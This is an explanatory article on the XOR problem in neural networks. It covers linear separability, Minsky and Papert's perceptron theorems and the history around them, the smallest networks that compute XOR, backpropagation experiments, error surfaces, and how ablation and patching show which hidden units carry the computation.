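# How single and redundant neural units solve XOR, and how to tell which units do the work

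## What XOR is and why a linear classifier cannot compute it

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way, because flipping either switch changes the light whatever the position of the other. XOR matters in the study of neural networks because it is the smallest task that a single classic artificial neuron cannot do. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* made this limit famous. Adding one layer of neurons removes it. Many different networks can then compute XOR, some with two or three neurons and some with far more than the task needs, and it is often unclear which neurons in a given network produce the answer.

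| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

When each input is 0 or 1, XOR equals $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, which is the sum of the inputs minus 2 if both are 1. Only the product term makes XOR difficult, since the rest is addition. With more than two inputs, XOR generalizes to parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1.

### Units and layers

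An artificial neuron, or *unit*, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the *bias*), and passes the sum through an *activation function*. The lecture notes by Roger Grosse, *Multilayer Perceptrons*, write this as

$$a = \varphi\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j + b\Big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the activation function and $a$ the unit's activation. The classic choice for $\varphi$ is a hard threshold: the unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds some number $\theta$, and 0 if not. (Threshold and bias are the same constant with opposite signs, $b = -\theta$.) Modern networks mostly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\varphi(z) = \max(0, z)$, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone.

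A feedforward network has its units in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its input. The layers between input and output are called *hidden layers*. Grosse says they have this name because nobody knows ahead of time what their units should compute, so the network has to learn it during training. Even the person who built and trained a network may therefore not know what its hidden units do.

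### Four demands that contradict one another

A single threshold unit with two inputs can do quite a lot. Give it weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, and it computes AND, because only the input (1, 1) pushes the sum past 1.5. For XOR, the four rows of the table put these conditions on the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and the threshold $\theta$:

- (0, 0) must give 0, so $0 \le \theta$.
- (1, 0) must give 1, so $w_1 > \theta$.
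- (0, 1) must give 1, so $w_2 > \theta$.
- (1, 1) must give 0, so $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$.

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Because $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least as large as $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$. The last condition requires the opposite, so no weights satisfy all four conditions, and more training cannot find them. In *The XOR Problem*, an online textbook chapter, a threshold unit goes through the four cases 100 times and still makes four mistakes in each of the last ten passes.

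The same fact can be shown geometrically. The four inputs are the corners of a square, and in XOR, opposite corners share a class. A threshold unit divides the plane with a straight line and outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Two classes that one straight line can divide are *linearly separable* (with more inputs, the line becomes a plane or a hyperplane). Grosse's *Linear Classification* proves that the XOR classes are not. If two points lie on the same side of a line, so does the whole segment between them. A line separating the classes would therefore have the segment joining the two 1-corners on one side and the segment joining the two 0-corners on the other. But these segments are the diagonals of the square, and they cross at (0.5, 0.5), which cannot be on both sides.

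A linear classifier can get at most three of the four XOR cases right. If any one of the four conditions is dropped, the other three no longer contradict each other. For example, a unit that computes OR errs only on (1, 1). A damaged network that still scores 75% in an XOR experiment may therefore be doing nothing that a linear classifier couldn't do. A network whose output never changes scores 50%.

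Of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs, 14 are linearly separable. The two exceptions are XOR and its negation, XNOR, which is 1 when the inputs agree. With three or four inputs, most functions are not separable. *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists 104 separable functions of three inputs, out of 256, and 1,882 of four inputs, out of 65,536. The separable share falls from 88% for two inputs to 41% for three and under 3% for four.

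Grosse also gives an example that looks more like a practical problem. Two different patterns each switch on four pixels in a 16-pixel image. Each pattern can slide to any position, and whatever falls off one edge reappears at the other. A linear classifier that recognises pattern A in all 16 positions must also assign the average of those 16 images to A. Every pixel in that average is 0.25, and the average for pattern B is the same image. A linear classifier therefore cannot separate the two patterns in all positions, just as it cannot separate the two classes in XOR, whose diagonals cross.

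### Why more linear layers do not help

An obvious remedy is to add layers, but layers of purely linear units add nothing. If the first layer computes $W_1x + b_1$ and the second applies $W_2$ and $b_2$ to the result, the two together compute

$$W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2W_1)x + (W_2b_1 + b_2),$$

which is one linear layer with different numbers in it. The same holds for a hundred layers.

Any linear function $f$ satisfies $f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1)$, because each side contains every weight once and the bias twice. To compute XOR, $f$ would have to be above the threshold at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and at or below it at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, but then the right side would be larger than the left. The equality also holds for any number of stacked linear layers.

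A single ReLU unit can make the two diagonal sums unequal. The unit $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ outputs 1 at the corner (1, 1) and 0 at the other three, so the sums are 1 and 0. On these four inputs it computes the product $x_1x_2$, the part of XOR that a linear function cannot compute. Grosse shows that a linear classifier can solve XOR when given this product as a third input, but concedes that he introduced the feature without deriving it. A network with a hidden layer can learn such features through training.

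Grosse's network for XOR follows the verbal definition, "one of the inputs is 1, but not both". It has two hidden threshold units. The first turns on when at least one input is 1, and the second turns on when both are. The output unit turns on when the first is on and the second is off. The hidden units map the four input pairs to three points. (0, 0) maps to (0, 0), both mixed inputs map to (1, 0), and (1, 1) maps to (1, 1). A straight line can separate (1, 0) from the other two points.

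### Which units produce the answer

A hidden layer can provide the nonlinearity XOR needs in several ways, all of which give the same network outputs. One unit may provide all of it, as the product unit does when the output unit also receives the two inputs directly. Several units may each provide part of it, as in Grosse's network. The layer may also contain more units than it needs, some of which could replace others.

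Reading the weights sometimes shows what each unit does, though trained networks are usually harder to interpret than hand-built ones. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* takes another function that is not linearly separable, "if x then y, else z", and first builds a network by hand, with one ReLU unit for "x and y" and another for "not x, and z". A trained network of the same shape gave accurate outputs, but the textbook describes its weights as difficult to explain. Some arithmetic shows that one unit roughly matches "x and y", and the other is an inverted version of the second hand-built unit, at zero exactly when x is false and z is true. But this network has only two hidden units, and a different training run can give quite different weights. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines networks that all reach 100% accuracy on a parity task, and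 has to intervene on every subset of their units to compare how they do it.

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which means removing a unit's contribution and measuring what changes. In *zero ablation*, the experimenter sets the unit's activation to zero while the rest of the network runs as before. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the question this answers as "Is this component necessary for the observed behavior?" A *necessary unit* is one whose removal alone makes the network fail.

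Both hidden units in Grosse's network are necessary. With the "both" unit set to zero, the network computes OR and gets three of the four cases right. With the "at least one" unit set to zero, it always outputs 0 and gets two right. This difference depends on an arbitrary design choice, so it doesn't show that the "at least one" unit matters more. *The XOR Problem* computes the same function with an "at least one" unit, a "not both" unit, and an output unit that turns on only when both are on. Setting the "not both" unit to zero makes this network always output 0, so it gets two cases right instead of three. The "both" and "not both" units carry the same information, but a "both" unit is normally 0, for three of the four inputs, while a "not both" unit is 0 for only one.

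Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and call it slightly more principled to substitute the unit's average over the data (*mean ablation*). Here, mean ablation removes the discrepancy. Both designs then compute OR, with the output threshold halfway between the relevant sums.

Size also matters, because removing enough of any network will hurt it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore compares the damage from removing a circuit, the part of a network supposed to carry out a given behaviour, with the damage from removing a random set of components of the same number and type. It covers five language models and six tasks. For most tasks, the circuits made of large components passed this test of necessity. Yet with one of the two methods for finding circuits, removing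 a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. A component can be necessary for many tasks and so reveal little about any one of them. A network that only computes XOR avoids this problem because it has no other tasks.

Researchers use the companion term *sufficient set* in two senses, each with its own test. In the first test, they remove everything except the chosen units and check whether the behaviour survives, as *Retrieval and competition* (2026) does with a model of proteins. In the second, usually called activation patching or an interchange intervention, they copy the chosen units' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes to what the first input would produce.

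The tests can give conflicting results for the same unit. If we run Grosse's network on (0, 0) but copy in the "at least one" unit's activation from a run on (1, 0), the output switches to 1, so that unit is sufficient to change the output. But if it is the only working hidden unit, the network computes OR, so it is not sufficient to compute XOR.

Sufficiency does not imply necessity either, because a network can have *backup units* that each do the same job, and it fails only when all of them are gone. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) explains why patching and ablation give different results in this case. The effect of patching a unit depends on how much its activation differs between the two inputs, whereas the effect of ablating it depends on how large its activation is on the present input, and neither quantity limits the other. In the paper's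 example with redundant units, patching any one of them flips the receiving part of the network, while ablating any one moves that part only half the distance needed to flip it.

Backups in language models can also be hard to spot. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads (components that move information between words) that hardly contribute until an experimenter disables, or ablates, the head that normally does the job. In one study they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only about 30% of it.

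*Load-sharing units* also respond alike, but the network needs their sum, so losing even one does damage. They can have exactly the same responses as backups and differ only in how much each contributes to the output. Suppose two units always turn on together and the output unit needs a total above 0.8. They are backups if each contributes 1, since either is enough alone, but they share the load if each contributes 0.5, since both are needed.

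| How the units solve the task | Remove one of them | Keep only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| One unit does everything | fails | works |
| Each unit does a different part | fails | fails |
| Backup units | works | works |
| Load-sharing units | fails | fails |

Ablation therefore distinguishes backup units from load-sharing units, whose responses can look identical. It does not distinguish load-sharing from division of labour, because both fail in both columns. Telling those two apart requires checking whether the units turn on for the same inputs or for different ones.

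## The perceptron: what Minsky and Papert proved in 1969

The perceptron that Minsky and Papert analysed had a layer of units between its input and its output, so it was more than a single threshold unit. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had named the machine and proposed it as a model of how a brain might store what it learns.

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a simple perceptron with three stages. The first is a "retina" of sensory points, each either on or off. The second is a set of *association units*. Each receives excitatory and inhibitory connections from random points on the retina, and fires if excitation minus inhibition reaches a threshold. The third is a set of response units, which add up the signals from the association units and compete to give the answer. Each association unit has a "value" that sets how much its signal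 counts. Learning changes only these values and leaves the random connections from the retina fixed. In the simplest scheme, a unit gains value whenever it is active.

The association units are therefore hidden units whose incoming weights never change. The response unit is a linear classifier whose only inputs are the features the association units compute.

Rosenblatt and his colleagues later proved that a perceptron can learn any task for which suitable output weights exist. This left open which tasks have such weights. Minsky and Papert (1967) took up that question in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, having found nothing about it in the large literature on perceptrons. The paper already contains the theorems on parity and connectedness for which their 1969 book became known.

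### The order of a predicate

A *predicate* is a yes-or-no property of the input, such as "an odd number of points are on". Minsky and Papert put no limit on the number of association units, and they let each one compute any function of the points it receives. They limited only how many points that could be. The *order* of a predicate $\psi$ is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\psi(x) = 1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_i \alpha_i\,\varphi_i(x) > \theta,$$

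where each association function $\varphi_i$ depends on at most $k$ inputs and the $\alpha_i$ are the output weights. Without such a limit there would be nothing to study, because one association unit connected to the whole retina could compute the answer by itself.

Some properties of a whole picture have a surprisingly low order. A figure is convex if no two of its points have a midpoint outside it. A perceptron can test this with units that each check three points, so the order of convexity is at most 3. Recognizing the complete outline of a circle takes at most order 4, since three points determine a circle and a unit can check whether a fourth point on it is missing. These tests need many units, though, and for these examples the number grows roughly as the number of points to the power $k$.

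Order 1 is enough for AND, OR and every other linearly separable function. XOR is not linearly separable, so its order is at least 2, and the formula $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ shows that 2 is enough. A perceptron can compute XOR with two association units that each pass on one input and a third that computes AND, using output weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0. Training can find such weights.

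The common claim that perceptrons cannot compute XOR is therefore true only of those whose association units each depend on a single input. The weakness of perceptrons is that training cannot create an AND unit if the fixed wiring lacks one.

### Parity needs a unit connected to every input

When there are only two inputs, it is easy to provide a unit that receives both. But Minsky and Papert proved that parity of $n$ bits has order $n$, so at least one association unit must depend on every input, however large $n$ is. Their proof assumes that some perceptron computes parity with association units of at most $k$ inputs each, then shows that $k$ cannot be smaller than $n$.

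Like XOR, any function of $k$ binary inputs is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. Minsky and Papert call such a product, which is 1 only when all of its inputs are 1, a *mask*. We can therefore replace every association unit with masks of at most $k$ inputs without changing the total that reaches the output unit.

Parity doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so if one set of weights computes it, the same weights assigned to shuffled inputs compute it too. Averaging the weights over all shuffles also gives a solution, because for any input pattern the new weighted sum is the average of the old ones, which are either all above the threshold or all below it. In this averaged solution, all masks with the same number of inputs have the same weight, which we call $\alpha_j$ for masks of $j$ inputs.

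Now suppose that $m$ of the $n$ inputs are on. The number of masks of size $j$ that are on is the number of ways to choose $j$ things from $m$, written $\binom{m}{j}$, which is a polynomial of degree $j$ in $m$. The output unit therefore receives

$$P(m) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \alpha_j \binom{m}{j},$$

a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the number of active inputs. It makes no difference any more which inputs they are.

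To compute parity, $P$ must be above the threshold at $m = 1, 3, 5, \dots$ and not above it at $m = 0, 2, 4, \dots$, so it must switch sides $n$ times between $m = 0$ and $m = n$. A polynomial of degree $k$ can switch at most $k$ times, so $k$ must be at least $n$.

For XOR the polynomial is $P(m) = m - 2\binom{m}{2} = 2m - m^2$, which takes the values 0, 1, 0 at $m = 0, 1, 2$. A straight line cannot rise and then fall, so XOR needs a parabola. Three-bit parity needs a cubic, $m - 2\binom{m}{2} + 4\binom{m}{3}$, which takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1 at $m = 0, 1, 2, 3$.

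The weights in these formulas double with each added input in the mask and alternate in sign: 1, −2, 4, −8, .... Minsky and Papert show that no other choice of weights avoids this growth. The mask that covers all $n$ inputs needs a weight at least $2^{n-1}$ times the gap between the totals for odd and even inputs, or 512 times the gap for ten inputs. A perceptron built only from masks also needs one for every non-empty set of inputs, so XOR takes 3 masks and ten-bit parity takes 1,023. Minsky and Papert considered this practically fatal for learning, since the machine would need at least $2^n$ presentations of the all-on pattern just to build up its largest weight.

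### Connectedness

Minsky and Papert proved that the order of the predicate "the black squares form a single piece" also grows without limit as the picture gets larger. Whether the black squares are connected is a more natural question to ask about a picture than whether their number is odd.

A small grid shows why units with two inputs are not enough. It has seven rows of four squares, and rows 1, 3, 5 and 7 are completely black. The figure is connected only if each of the three rows between them contains at least one black square. By the same averaging argument as for parity, a perceptron of order 2 can use only three numbers: how many black squares those three rows contain, how many pairs of these squares share a row, and how many pairs do not.

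If the gaps contain 4, 1 and 1 black squares, the figure is connected and the three numbers are 6, 6 and 9. If the gaps instead contain 3, 3 and 0, the last full row is cut off, but the three numbers are the same. The output unit therefore receives the same total in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. Minsky and Papert extend the argument to any fixed order by using more and longer rows.

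Neither parity nor connectedness is hard to compute step by step. For parity, a program can read the inputs one at a time and flip a single stored bit for each 1. For connectedness, Minsky and Papert give a program that only has to track two positions in the picture. Their theorems concern the resources needed to reach the answer in one parallel step, by adding up evidence from many small parts of the input.

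### Machines with more layers

The limit on single threshold units was known before 1969. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes a 1961 review in which Hawkins wrote that XOR needs a second layer and called the limits of a single layer "extremely severe". Minsky and Papert used the same fact, stated for XNOR, as a preliminary example in their 1967 paper and called it "almost trivial". Researchers also knew that more layers remove the limit, since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function.

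Minsky and Papert gave a two-layer solution for parity. They took it from the machines of A. Gamba, whose association units are threshold units that may depend on the entire input. For $n$ inputs, one hidden unit turns on when at least one input is on, another when at least two are on, and so on up to $n$. The output unit adds these signals with alternating signs and turns on if the total is positive. For two inputs, this is "at least one" minus "both", which is Grosse's network for XOR.

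Parity thus takes $n$ hidden threshold units instead of $2^n - 1$ masks. With three inputs, setting the "at least one" unit to zero leaves 4 of the 8 cases right, zeroing the "at least two" unit leaves 5, and zeroing the "all three" unit leaves 7. Every unit is necessary, although removing the "all three" unit changes the answer for only one input pattern.

Despite this result, Minsky and Papert were not optimistic about multilayer machines. In 1967 they were "quite certain" that the deeper geometric properties would remain out of reach, and they conjectured that a Gamba machine would need an enormous number of hidden units to recognise connectedness. They had no proof. Order is no longer a useful measure when every hidden unit may depend on every input, and they could not apply the averaging method to the weights inside the hidden units. They admitted that they did not understand these machines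 very well.

The 1969 book has the same mixture of confidence and doubt. In it, Minsky and Papert call the extension to many layers "sterile", but they present this as an intuitive judgement and consider it an important research problem to confirm or reject it. In a 1971 report for funding agencies, they wrote that almost nothing was known about Gamba's type of machine, and that they believed it could do little more than a perceptron of low order. That belief is hard to reconcile with their own construction, in which such a machine computes a predicate of order $n$ with only $n$ hidden units.

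Nobody had a reliable way to train the hidden layer. Hawkins said so in 1961, and the groups that Olazaran interviewed had all run into the problem. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had a training rule with guaranteed results for one layer. For two layers, they had a procedure that adjusted whichever first-layer units needed the least change, and turned to the second layer only if that failed. In 1962 Widrow reported some successes with three units in the first layer and one in the second, more than XOR requires. But the procedure wasn't guaranteed to work in general. He told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general rule.

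### Whether the book ended the funding

According to a popular account, the book destroyed this line of research. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron*, for example, says the critique triggered the first "AI winter", a long period of reduced funding in the 1970s. Minsky and Papert did want to influence funding. Minsky told Olazaran that they set out to work out what such machines could do when perceptron researchers were trying to get money for bigger ones without seeming to get anywhere. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and said it was driven partly by seeing funds and energy wasted on misleading applications. He added that most of the motivation was more fundamental, and that over half of the book reports things perceptrons can do.

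The dates do not fit the popular account very well. Two of the main groups gave up neural networks around 1965 or 1966, at least three years before the book appeared. Widrow's group moved to adaptive filters, where its one-layer training rule worked very well and was later used in modems and echo cancellers for telephone lines. The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was running out of money and had also failed to train more than one layer. It turned to *symbolic AI*, which programs computers to manipulate explicit symbols and rules, and began building a mobile robot called Shakey.

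The later cuts also went far beyond perceptrons. The Open University notes that almost every area of AI that relied on US government money lost much of its budget in the early 1970s. Minsky and Papert's book about perceptrons can hardly explain cuts to the approach they favoured. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* treats Minsky's criticism as one factor among several and points to disappointing progress in machine translation, which the government had funded heavily.

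Minsky and Papert may still have had some influence, because their campaign began before the book was published. Around 1963 they decided to write about the limits of perceptrons, and Minsky had already been arguing with Rosenblatt at conferences for years. Minsky had also consulted for the SRI group, whose leader, Charles Rosen, complained to Olazaran that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". When the group changed direction, it hired one of Minsky's former students to teach its members the programming language of symbolic AI. Olazaran thinks Minsky probably had considerable influence on the decision to change direction.

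Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) argues that the proofs alone did not settle the controversy. People came to read them as showing that neural networks had no future because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own authorities and system for distributing resources. The theorems do not support that reading, since they leave the question of multilayer machines open. But Olazaran's interviews also contain a simpler, technical reason for the decline. Widrow and Rosen could not train a second layer, and they knew this independently of the theorems and the rise of symbolic AI. Minsky and Papert's book seems more likely to have discouraged people from returning to the problem than to have driven the first groups away from it.

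### The reply of 1988

People did return to it in the 1980s, and in 1986 networks trained by backpropagation, which adjusts the weights of every layer, learned XOR. Their developers thought this answered the book. Minsky and Papert disagreed, and in a new chapter for the book's 1988 reissue, they claimed that little of significance had changed since 1969.

Papert summarises their main objection in his essay of the same year. The new networks had only solved toy problems, and no theory showed that they would still work at a realistic size. Parity illustrates this concern, because the weights a perceptron needs look manageable for two bits, and only analysis of larger cases reveals how quickly they grow. Minsky and Papert were right that no such theory existed, but they also predicted that networks trained in this way would fail to scale up, because training would be too slow, get stuck in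 poor solutions or require extremely large weights. Today's large language models, trained with the same basic method, show that this prediction was wrong as a general claim.

Papert's essay also discusses one of the 1986 networks, which needed 2,232 training steps to learn XOR, or 558 for each of the four input pairs. Papert asked what makes the task slow to learn, rather than whether the result was impressive. XOR combines two simpler tasks, answering yes to (1, 0) and answering yes to (0, 1), and each is much easier to learn separately. He saw the slow learning as a mild example of the difficulty added by putting two tasks into the same network, and he pointed out that for perceptrons this added difficulty can be arbitrarily large.

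The theorem behind this last remark concerns a retina divided into three equal regions, A, B and C. "More points are on in A than in C" has order 1, and so does "more points are on in B than in C", but the order of the predicate that requires both grows without limit as the regions get larger. This result, too, depends on restricting what association units can receive. As Minsky and Papert had shown in 1967, a network with two hidden threshold units can solve the combined task. One unit compares A with C, the other compares B with C, and the output unit turns on when both are on.

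## The smallest networks that learn XOR

If hidden units can receive both inputs, a network needs only one hidden unit to compute XOR when the inputs also connect directly to the output unit, and two when they don't.

### Two ReLU units

Take a network with two ReLU hidden units and no direct connections:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

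The network's answer is 1 if $y$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The last two columns of the table give $y$ after zero ablation of each hidden unit.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Answer | $y$ without $h_1$ | $y$ without $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 (wrong) |

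Without $h_1$, the network always outputs 0 and gets two of the four cases right. Without $h_2$, it computes OR and gets three right. The network therefore needs both units. Together they map the four inputs to the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the two inputs that contain a single 1 both map to (1, 0). The output unit can then separate (1, 0) from the other two points with a straight line.

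The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative here, so the ReLU in $h_1$ has no effect and $h_1$ is just the sum of the inputs. All of the nonlinearity comes from $h_2$, but removing $h_1$ does more damage than removing $h_2$.

Grosse's network has an OR unit and an AND unit. On binary inputs, OR equals $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ and AND equals $x_1x_2$. The output unit subtracts AND from OR, so each hidden unit supplies half of the term $-2x_1x_2$ that makes XOR nonlinear. The network has the same ablation scores as the ReLU network, so these scores cannot distinguish a network in which one unit provides all of the nonlinearity from one in which two units share it.

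Mean ablation gives different scores for the ReLU network, but they are no easier to interpret. The average of $h_1$ over the four inputs is 1, and the network gets three cases right instead of two when $h_1$ is fixed at that value. The average of $h_2$ is 0.25. Fixing $h_2$ there makes $y$ exactly 0.5 for both mixed inputs, which is too low to count as 1, so the network gets only one case right. It would get three right if the output threshold were 0.4, even though the intact network works equally well with either threshold.

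### One hidden unit with direct connections

Since $h_1$ only passes on the sum of the inputs, direct connections from the inputs to the output can replace it:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 - 2\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

This network uses one hidden unit to give the same $y$ in every row of the table. If we remove that unit, the output is $x_1 + x_2$, which gives the answers of OR.

The same design works with threshold units. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, describes a network whose hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. That unit then sends −2 to the output unit, which has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each input directly with a weight of 1.

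Without the direct connections, one such hidden unit is not enough, because the output depends on the inputs only through a single weighted sum. Threshold units, ReLUs and sigmoid units (which replace the hard threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve) never reduce their output when this sum grows, so the network's output can cross its threshold only once. The network can therefore do no more than a single threshold unit. This argument does not apply to a hidden unit whose activation rises and then falls.

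The number of units XOR needs therefore depends on the wiring and the activation function. Including biases, the network with direct input-to-output connections has seven weights, and the network with two hidden units has nine.

### What backpropagation learned in 1986

These networks are easy to build by hand, but Widrow's group and others had failed to find a reliable way for a network to learn the weights of its hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues presented a procedure for this in a 1986 chapter. The procedure needs an activation function with a usable slope. A hard threshold has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is infinite, so they used the sigmoid $f(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$.

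For each training pattern, the network first computes its output $o$ and compares it with the target $t$. The error signal at the output unit is

$$\delta = (t - o)\,o(1 - o),$$

where $o(1-o)$ is the slope of the sigmoid. This signal then travels backwards. A hidden unit with activation $h_j$ and outgoing weight $v_j$ receives

$$\delta_j = h_j(1 - h_j)\,v_j\,\delta.$$

Each weight changes by the product of the learning rate, the error signal of the unit it leads to, and the activation of the unit it comes from. The factor $h_j(1-h_j)$ is largest at an activation of 0.5 and close to zero when the unit is almost fully on or off. Rumelhart and colleagues thought this made learning more stable, because units that have "committed" to being on or off change little. The same factor makes a unit committed to the wrong response learn very slowly.

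Training has to start from small random weights. If two hidden units start with equal weights, they receive equal error signals and stay equal. They then act as one unit, which can't solve XOR without direct connections from the inputs to the output.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, using either one hidden unit with direct connections or two hidden units without them. They published the weights of one network with a single hidden unit, which solved XOR after 558 passes through the four patterns. Papert discussed the slowness of this run. The solution is a mirror image of the hand-built design. The hidden unit turns on when neither input is on, and then switches the output off. The direct connections switch the output off when both inputs are on. Without its hidden unit, the network would answer 1 unless both inputs were on, and so get three of the four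 cases right.

Only two of the hundreds of runs failed, both with two hidden units, and both ended in the same state. The network gave the correct output for (0, 0) and (1, 0) but gave 0.5 for the other two inputs. When the second input was on, both hidden units turned on and their effects on the output cancelled out. One run was still stuck after 6,587 presentations of each pattern, and further training only made the weights larger. Rumelhart and colleagues called this state a *local minimum*, meaning that no small change in the weights would reduce the error. They noted that the network escaped from it with a learning rate of 0.5 or more instead of 0.25.

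Yves Chauvin tested whether more hidden units make learning faster. The average number of presentations needed to learn XOR fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. The trend was roughly $280 - 33\log_2 H$ for $H$ hidden units, so each doubling reduced the average by about 33 presentations. The learning rate mattered more. With eight hidden units, raising it from 0.1 to 0.75 reduced the average from about 450 presentations to 68, but even higher rates made learning unstable.

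Backpropagation also learned parity for up to eight bits. In a four-bit network with four hidden units, the number of active hidden units equalled the number of zeros in the input. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that they had not known of this kind of solution until the network found it, though it is a mirror image of the counting solution that Minsky and Papert had already described.

A recent replication, cybertronai's *XOR*, had more failures. With two hidden units, 25 of 30 runs learned XOR within 5,000 passes, and with one hidden unit and direct connections, 29 of 30 did. The network with one hidden unit was slower, taking a median of 1,005 passes against 730 for the network with two. cybertronai attributes the higher failure rate to leaving out a step that disturbs the weights of stuck runs, but the 1986 chapter describes no such step in the XOR runs. Differences in the starting weights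 may also matter. When cybertronai used smaller starting weights, the median for two hidden units rose to 1,648 passes.

### Sixteen solutions from two strategies

Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, mapped all the ways a network with two hidden units can compute XOR. With threshold units, each of the three units (two hidden, one output) computes one of the 14 linearly separable functions of its two inputs. That gives $14^3 = 2{,}744$ combinations, of which 16 compute XOR. These 16 form pairs that differ only in the order of the hidden units, so there are eight different designs.

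These eight designs use two strategies. In both, the two hidden units single out opposite corners of the square of inputs. In the first strategy, which Grosse's network uses, the corners are (0, 0) and (1, 1). In the second, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so one hidden unit responds to "$x_1$ but not $x_2$", the other responds to "$x_2$ but not $x_1$", and the output unit turns on if either does. Each hidden unit can also be inverted, so that it is off at its corner and on at the other three, which gives four versions of each strategy.

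Bland then searched many millions of weight settings for sigmoid networks that compute XOR. The solutions fell into 16 groups, each centred on one of the 16 threshold solutions. He could connect any two solutions in the same group through a chain of other solutions, but he found no such chain between groups. Each group forms a nearly flat-bottomed basin in the error, so training can stop at many different weights within it, all giving essentially the same network design.

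ReLU networks also have only a few kinds of solution. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) examines 296 trained networks with two ReLU hidden units and finds six qualitatively different solutions to XOR. A ReLU unit is off on one side of a line in the input plane and active on the other. Of the 592 lines in these networks, all but two have one of four typical angles, and all but 19 lie at one of two typical distances.

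XOR solutions occupy a small part of weight space. In *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers estimated that threshold units with random weights compute XOR about 0.13% of the time with two hidden units and 0.5% of the time with one hidden unit and direct connections. Learning therefore depends on whether training can move the weights from an ordinary starting point into one of these small regions.

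### Local minima, saddle points and plateaus

The *error surface* gives the network's total error for every setting of its weights, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to move downhill on it. It makes no progress where the surface is flat, which can happen at a *saddle point* as well as at a local minimum. At a saddle point, some directions still lead down. On a *plateau*, the slope is so small that training appears to have stopped.

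For one hidden unit with direct connections, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers proved that there are no local minima except the solutions themselves. They used targets of 0.1 and 0.9, because a sigmoid reaches 0 and 1 only with infinite weights. To give 0.1 or 0.9, the output unit must receive a total input of about −2.2 or +2.2. Now add the totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and subtract those for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The bias and the direct connections cancel out, since they are linear, and what remains is

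$$v\,\big[f(w_0) - f(w_0 + w_1) - f(w_0 + w_2) + f(w_0 + w_1 + w_2)\big] \approx -8.8,$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_0$ are the hidden unit's incoming weights and bias, and $v$ is its outgoing weight. The hidden unit must supply this entire amount. But whenever the bracket is not zero, some $v$ satisfies the equation, and the direct connections and output bias can then be set to fit. The bracket is zero only if $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 + w_2 + 2w_0 = 0$. Almost any hidden unit that responds to both inputs can therefore be part of an exact solution, though $v$ may have to be very large.

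All other flat points at finite weights are saddle points, and they take up no volume in the space of weights. The published version of the result, *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network* (1996), concludes that training with a method such as backpropagation with momentum reaches the solution "in the limit with probability one". The one failure with this wiring in cybertronai's replication does not contradict the theorem, because a real run ends long before the limit.

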